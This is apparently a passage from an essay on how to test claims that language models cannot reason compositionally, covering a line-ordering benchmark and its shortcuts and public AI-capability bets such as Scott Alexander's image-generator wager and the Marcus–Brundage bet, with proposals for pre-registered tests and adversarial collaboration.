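| Model and number of people | First wording right | Second wording right | R | D | U |
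|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, 4 to 1,024 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 54.6% | 12.6% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4.1, 1,024 | 77.5% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 10.5% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.4 at high effort, 4 to 1,024 | 99.9% | 99.4% | about 99% | about 0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 at high effort, 2,048 | 94.0% | 65.0% | about 63% | about 4% | 33% |

GPT-5-mini was about equally accurate on the two wordings, but it got one version right and the other wrong in a third of the pairs, which comparing accuracies alone would not show. Rewording isn't the main reason, because the model also changed its answer about 25 per cent of the time when given exactly the same puzzle twice. GPT-4.1 changed its answer on about 4 per cent of identical puzzles and 12 per cent of reworded ones, averaged over all sizes, so wording matters more for that model. Any test that compares two wordings also needs to measure how often the model changes its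 answer when the wording stays the same.

Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" left the logic of the problems unchanged, but it reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy on the first wording from 93.1 to 70.9 per cent. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 81.4 to 86.2 per cent. This is good evidence that these models did not always apply one general rule for ordering, at least when they had to answer quickly.

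The paper concludes that "even strong models fail" the competence condition, but its main comparison was run with extended reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 77.1 per cent of the first wordings right. At high effort, it got 99.9 per cent of the first wordings right (about two mistakes in 1,800 puzzles) and 99.4 per cent of the second (about 11 in another 1,800). It still fails a condition that demands perfection, but any person would fail it too, so the problem of logical form also applies here.

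### The shortcut and the last block

GPT-5.4's result with 1,024 people does not show that it can link more than a thousand comparisons, because the questions allow a shortcut, which Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. Every question is about the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them appears in only one comparison. In the example with four people, Amy appears only in "Amy is in front of Bob". Someone who knows that the question is always about the two ends can conclude from this that Amy is at the front, and answer "yes" without reading the other comparisons.

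The puzzle with 1,024 people is therefore harder mainly because the useful sentence is harder to find. A high score refutes the claim that no model can answer such questions, but it doesn't show whether a model can chain even three comparisons, let alone a thousand.

With 2,048 people, GPT-5.4's accuracy at high effort fell to 94.0 per cent on the first wording and 65.0 per cent on the second. This drop may not mean that the model's ability breaks down somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 people, because the program also changed the way it reworded the sentences. In the smaller puzzles that GPT-5.4 received, the program reversed the comparisons from some point in the line to the back. With 2,048 people, it reversed each comparison independently with a probability of one half.

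This affects the shortcut. Under the first rule, the person at the back always appears in a sentence such as "Dan is behind Cara", and the person at the front nearly always appears in one such as "Amy is in front of Bob". Each sentence begins with the name in the question and directly indicates which end that person is near. Under the second rule, both people have such a sentence in only a quarter of the puzzles. The fall to 65.0 per cent may therefore come from the greater length, the loss of this clue, the mixture of phrases, or some combination.

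Another result suggests that the rewording rule matters. When GPT-5.4 answered the smaller puzzles without reasoning, it got 82.6 per cent of the second wordings right under the first rule, but 74.9 per cent when the researchers spread the reversed comparisons evenly along the line. Running the puzzles with 1,024 people at high effort under the rule used for 2,048 would help to separate the effect of the rule from that of length. The rule does not affect the first wording, so the smaller fall there, to 94.0 per cent, is better evidence that length has an effect.

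The researchers had also caught a worse shortcut in an earlier version. Each puzzle begins with a list of everyone's names, which the program had printed in the same order as the line. After training on such puzzles, a small model scored at least 99 per cent at every size up to 2,048. Once the researchers shuffled the list, its average on the two wordings fell to about 64 per cent. Checking the training data for copies would not have revealed this, because every puzzle was new and nobody had leaked any answers.

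In the second task family, reported more briefly, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules of the form "if A and B, then C". With 32 rules, all eight models scored within four points of guessing on the first wording. These models had little or no room to reason in writing. The TC⁰ bound would lead us to expect this result for large enough problems of this kind, though it does not imply that the difficulty should start at 32 rules.

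### A benchmark as a refutation criterion

With some changes, the puzzles about people in line could test a claim about compositional reasoning:

> No language model released before 2027 can reliably work out an order by combining comparisons. Each puzzle describes a line of 512 people and asks whether one person is in front of another, where neither is at an end of the line. The model may write 60,000 tokens and use no tools. To refute the claim, a model must get both wordings right in at least 95 per cent of 1,000 new pairs of puzzles at each of three distances between the two people (4, 32 and 256 places).

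People in the middle of the line appear in two comparisons, one that puts them in front of somebody and one behind, so the end-of-line shortcut no longer works. The length of the puzzle stays the same while the number of comparisons to combine changes. The testers should shuffle the names and reverse each comparison at random in both wordings and at every distance, so that a fall in accuracy can't come from a change in the rewording rule. A program can generate the puzzles after the model's release and compute the answers from the order, which avoids leaked answers and most faulty items. Reviewers should still read a random sample of the puzzles, including some that models get right.

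The pass mark applies to R because a model that always said "yes" would get both wordings right half the time. A score clearly above one half would refute the stronger claim that models can't combine comparisons at all. With 1,000 pairs, a model that couldn't combine them would hardly ever score above 56 per cent by luck.

Before treating a low score as evidence for the claim, testers should confirm that the model can answer when the two people are neighbours, with the same format and number of sentences. They should also send some puzzles twice unchanged, count unfinished answers separately, and try a larger token limit and at least one other harness. If the new limit or harness raises the score a lot, the first score reflected the test conditions.

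GPT-5.4's scores don't show whether it would pass, since all its questions were about the ends of the line. A pass would refute the claim as worded. Given the history of the name list, a critic could reasonably still suspect another shortcut, but should then say what it is and write puzzles on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer.

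## Predictions and wagers fixed before the result

People who argue about a benchmark score usually decide what it means after seeing it. A few have written down in advance what AI systems would fail to do, sometimes with money at stake. The best-documented of these predictions was about image generators, so it bears only indirectly on language models.

### Five pictures

In June 2022, OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2, could draw all the objects in a request but often mixed up how they fit together. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, recalls guessing that a few months of research would fix this. A reader called Vitor disagreed. He thought the mistakes came from the lack of an internal model of the world, which he called "the very heart of the issue", and that language models lacked one too. Truly solving the problem seemed to him "AI-complete", meaning about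 as hard as building human-level intelligence.

They bet $100 on five pictures:

- a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, in stained glass
- a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat, in oils
- a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail, as digital art
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick, as a 3D render
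- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art

Alexander would choose the best image generator available on 1 June 2025, and it would get ten attempts at each of the five pictures. He would win if, for at least three of the pictures, at least one attempt was right in every detail. If the two men disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

Even an unreliable generator would probably meet this pass mark. One that gets one image in ten right has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and so about a 77 per cent chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. The bet could therefore refute the claim that image generators cannot draw such scenes, but not the claim that they draw them unreliably.

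Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball correctly. Imagen did not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. Partly because of this change, he excused a robot that hardly looked like a farmer. Surge AI, which supplies human ratings of AI output, asked ten raters to check the images, and only the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly over whether one llama had a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim in *Open Thread 245*.

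In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Surge AI's Edwin Chen (2024) reported a second check with newer generators, in which DALL·E 3 passed on two prompts and Midjourney on none. The optimists had again expected a win too soon, as forecasters in Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) had put the chance of one in 2023 at 90 per cent.

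On the day of the deadline, GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly, each on the first try according to Alexander. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, after deciding that the basketball counted as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander reports that Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had changed the terms slightly and had twice announced victory without consulting him. Alexander apologised.

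### What the win showed

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but denied that image generators had mastered compositionality. In less than an hour, he found half a dozen requests that GPT-4o got wrong. One was for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and GPT-4o failed four times in a row. Marcus also suspected that the five original prompts, which had been public for three years, had entered the training data.

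Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Alexander replied that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of similar difficulty. Marcus himself had reported one such success, an image of a scientist in a nightclub holding a frisbee with a basketball on top, both in the right colours. But Marcus was right that performance fell as requests became more complicated. Alexander had found the same when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key. He suggested that the generator was like a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, but admitted he couldn't prove this.

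Vitor's prediction followed from his claim only if drawing three of the five scenes required a true solution to the problem. GPT-4o's success means that either drawing them did not require one, or the problem is easier than building a human-level intelligence. The result also weakens his argument about language models, since he had blamed both kinds of failure on the same missing world model. But it does not test whether a language model can combine two facts or follow a chain of comparisons.

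### "Three plus five equals"

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning. In an appendix, they gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and found that it could not complete them properly. They predicted the same failure for any model trained only on text, writing that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

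The claim about arithmetic is a denial with no time limit, so one success would refute it. GPT-3, which had learned from text alone, supplied some evidence against it within weeks, in August 2020, when it correctly answered that seven frogs are on a log if there were six, two leave and three join. That answer might be a lucky guess, but the claim is false, because researchers have since found general-purpose language models that add reliably, at least with small numbers, and have studied how they do it. Even GPT-2 small added three numbers perfectly once Pîslar and colleagues had trained it to.

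The original prompt would have been a poor way to show this. The sum of three and five appears all over the internet, so a model could complete the sentence from memory even if no one had published the test. Sums of longer, randomly chosen numbers would have been better.

The broader thesis about meaning survives, because the arithmetic prediction follows from it only if nobody can add without understanding what numbers mean, and a defender can give up that assumption. *To Dissect an Octopus* offers a related defence of the best-known thought experiment in Bender and Koller's paper, calling its scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic". In the thought experiment, an octopus that has only overheard messages between two people has to advise one of them on building a coconut catapult or fighting off a bear. The defence is reasonable for an imaginary octopus but weaker for a statement about what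 any pure language model can do, which reads like a prediction. Because Bender and Koller were not making a bet, there was no judge and no agreement about what they would concede if the prediction failed.

### The prompts for GPT-3

Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, published a more varied set of 157 tests. In one, someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

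They also warned that these numbers were "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult, tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those that the game handled well, without recording how many. Prompts chosen this way can show that a model makes certain mistakes, but not how often.

Alexander later took six prompts that GPT-3 had failed and tried them on a newer version. Davis and Marcus (2022) report in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that four answers were now correct, one was questionable and one was wrong. They objected that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. The problem is even worse when a model's output is partly random. If GPT-3 had a 50% chance of answering each prompt correctly on each attempt, about half of its old failures would become successes on a retest even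 if the model hadn't improved.

Davis and Marcus reran the whole collection of prompts with duplicates removed. The newer model succeeded on 40 of 80, or 50 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in 2020. A difference that small could easily be chance. They noticed fewer bizarre answers, but the newer model also got the frog problem wrong, answering five.

GPT-4 did much better in 2023, when a forum user tried 15 of Marcus's published problems on it and reported that it solved them all. By then the problems had been online for years, many with comments explaining the mistakes, so GPT-4 could have benefited from seeing them in training. The results were the same on a few reworded versions, which is some evidence against that explanation.

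The GPT-3 tests were not predictions about later models, and Marcus and Davis had asked people not to use them to measure progress. They therefore had nothing to concede after seeing GPT-4's answers. For the same reason, GPT-3's failures in 2020 are weak evidence for any claim about what language models in general cannot do.

### The wager between Marcus and Brundage

In December 2024, Marcus agreed terms with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

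- Four are tasks that they would expect of ordinary adults: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
- Two need expert ability: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs.
- Four are at the limit of what people can do: writing Pulitzer-standard books, writing Oscar-standard screenplays, making Nobel-standard discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

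Brundage wins the bet, which is still open, if AI systems can do at least eight of its tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Someone who accepts such odds should be at least 91 per cent sure of winning (20,000/22,000). In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 per cent chance.

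The terms address several problems Alexander and Vitor had run into. The two sides must agree on a panel of judges, who may take months to decide. The judges are to consider what is feasible with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to each task, but ten entirely separate systems would not count. Leakage is less of a worry than with fixed prompts, because most tasks require new material, such as a film the system has not seen.

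But the bet is a poor test of whether language models can reason. A system could do everything on the list that ordinary adults and experts can do, and also convert the proofs, but still score only seven. Marcus would then win, even though such a system would hardly lack compositional reasoning. Both men agree in the terms that a win for Brundage would be strong evidence of general ability, but they don't say what a score below eight would show. The bet also covers "AI systems" of any kind, so Marcus could lose it and still hold that a language model alone would have failed.

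The judges may also have to decide what counts as part of the system. The task about learning new video games resembles ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra did much better with OpenAI's harness than with the standard one. Whether the higher score would count depends on how much adaptation the judges allow.

### When a sceptic proposes a new test

Each time a system passes one of these tests, someone proposes a harder one and someone else complains that the standard has changed. In *Reports on Informal Experiments*, Davis lists later tests of object parts, rhyme, metre, mathematics and science.

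The sceptics' best defence is that a few prompts were only ever a sample of a general ability. Similarly, a teacher who sets a new exam every year is not changing the standard, because last year's paper would now test memory. Marcus had already made this argument in June 2022, long before GPT-4o drew the five pictures, when he wrote that the real question was whether "the general phenomena" could be replicated, not the particular prompts. The defence was therefore not an ad hoc rescue in Lakatos's sense.

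The best objection is that people present the proxy as decisive for as long as systems fail it. Vitor called the failures the heart of the issue, and Bender and Koller extended one failure by GPT-2 to every pure language model. If failing a test is evidence for an incapacity claim, passing it has to be evidence against the claim, as a matter of probability theory. Let H be the claim. Bayes' theorem gives its probability after a pass:

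P(H | pass) = P(pass | H) P(H) / [P(pass | H) P(H) + P(pass | not H) P(not H)]

Suppose a sceptic starts out 60 per cent sure of H. The effect of the result depends on how likely a pass would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false:

| Test | Chance of a pass if H is true | Chance of a pass if H is false | Belief in H after a failure | Belief in H after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
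| Nearly decisive | 10% | 70% | 82% | 18% |
| Weak proxy | 60% | 80% | 75% | 53% |

A sceptic can defend either row. But someone who becomes 82 per cent sure of the claim after a failure cannot respond to a pass by calling the test a weak proxy and settling at 53 per cent. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they treat a pass as decisive and blame a failure on a bad prompt. A sceptic can fairly propose a new test after a pass if their confidence in the claim has fallen by the right amount.

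### Rules for judging an advance prediction

Both sides can most easily prevent this by writing down, before the test, how each result would change their views. They can give probabilities, as in the table, or name the claim they would withdraw. Vitor and Alexander agreed on who would pay whom but not on what the result would show, so the argument about "mastery" began as soon as the bet ended.

Testers should keep the test items hidden until the system has answered them. To prove that they haven't changed the items in the meantime, they can publish a hash in advance, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone edited it. Testing a closed model reveals the questions to the company that runs it, so each set is safe to use only once. Testers can still publish the rule for making the items and a few examples, so that critics can object to the test before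 it is run.

Both sides should also agree on a judge in advance and leave the verdict to that person. Alexander had named Gwern as judge but began by marking the pictures himself, and the raters soon disagreed with him. The wording caused some of the trouble. For example, most raters thought the cat should wear the top hat, but the sentence also allows the man to wear it. A trial run with an older system would reveal such ambiguities before they affect the result. The Marcus–Brundage panel will have a harder job, because reasonable people can disagree about what counts as a "Pulitzer-caliber" book.

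The terms also need to state what counts as part of the system and how many attempts it gets. Alexander's rules let a person pick a correct picture out of ten, so the person helped produce the result. That is acceptable for a claim about what a generator can ever produce, but a claim about reliability should count the first picture or all ten. If a model's restrictions make the agreed test impossible, as Imagen's did, both sides should agree on the change before anyone sees the results.

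### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and commit to it before they know the result. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the practice as an alternative to exchanging hostile papers. Each side has a reason to look for flaws that would favour the other, and both must accept the test's auxiliary assumptions before they know which side those assumptions will help. The test narrows their disagreement, though it may not end it.

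The wager between Marcus and Brundage comes close to this. The two opponents wrote the terms together and improved them after outsiders raised problems. The proof task originally covered any proof in the mathematical literature. Daniel Litt objected to how it was set up and discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had first framed the challenge. Marcus and Brundage then narrowed the task to 20 papers from different areas of mathematics that rely on results already in computer-checked libraries. The system has to convert all 20 correctly. But Brundage accepted tasks that Marcus had proposed in earlier essays, and the two did not design an experiment to distinguish between their views of how language models work.

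Marcus's latest prediction would be a good starting point for a proper collaboration. He expects clear failures of compositionality to be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models. This follows much more directly from the incapacity claim than a prediction about screenplays does, but "easy to find" needs a definition. For language models, the two sides could agree on something like this:

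The sceptic and the defender each write 200 text problems that combine familiar parts in new ways, and show them only to a judge they have both accepted. The judge removes any problem that fewer than 90 per cent of a panel of adults solve. A named model then answers each remaining problem once, without tools and within 20,000 tokens. If it gets at least 95 per cent of the sceptic's problems right, the sceptic withdraws the claim that this model cannot reliably combine known parts. If it gets at least 95 per cent of the defender's problems right but less than 75 per cent of the sceptic's, the defender accepts that claim. After any other result, neither side claims victory.

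The sceptic may search freely for weaknesses, but the human panel stops them from winning with problems that are unclear or too difficult. The defender's problems show whether the model can handle the format. If the model fails on both the sceptic's and the defender's problems, the two sides should look for a fault in the test before they argue about compositional reasoning.
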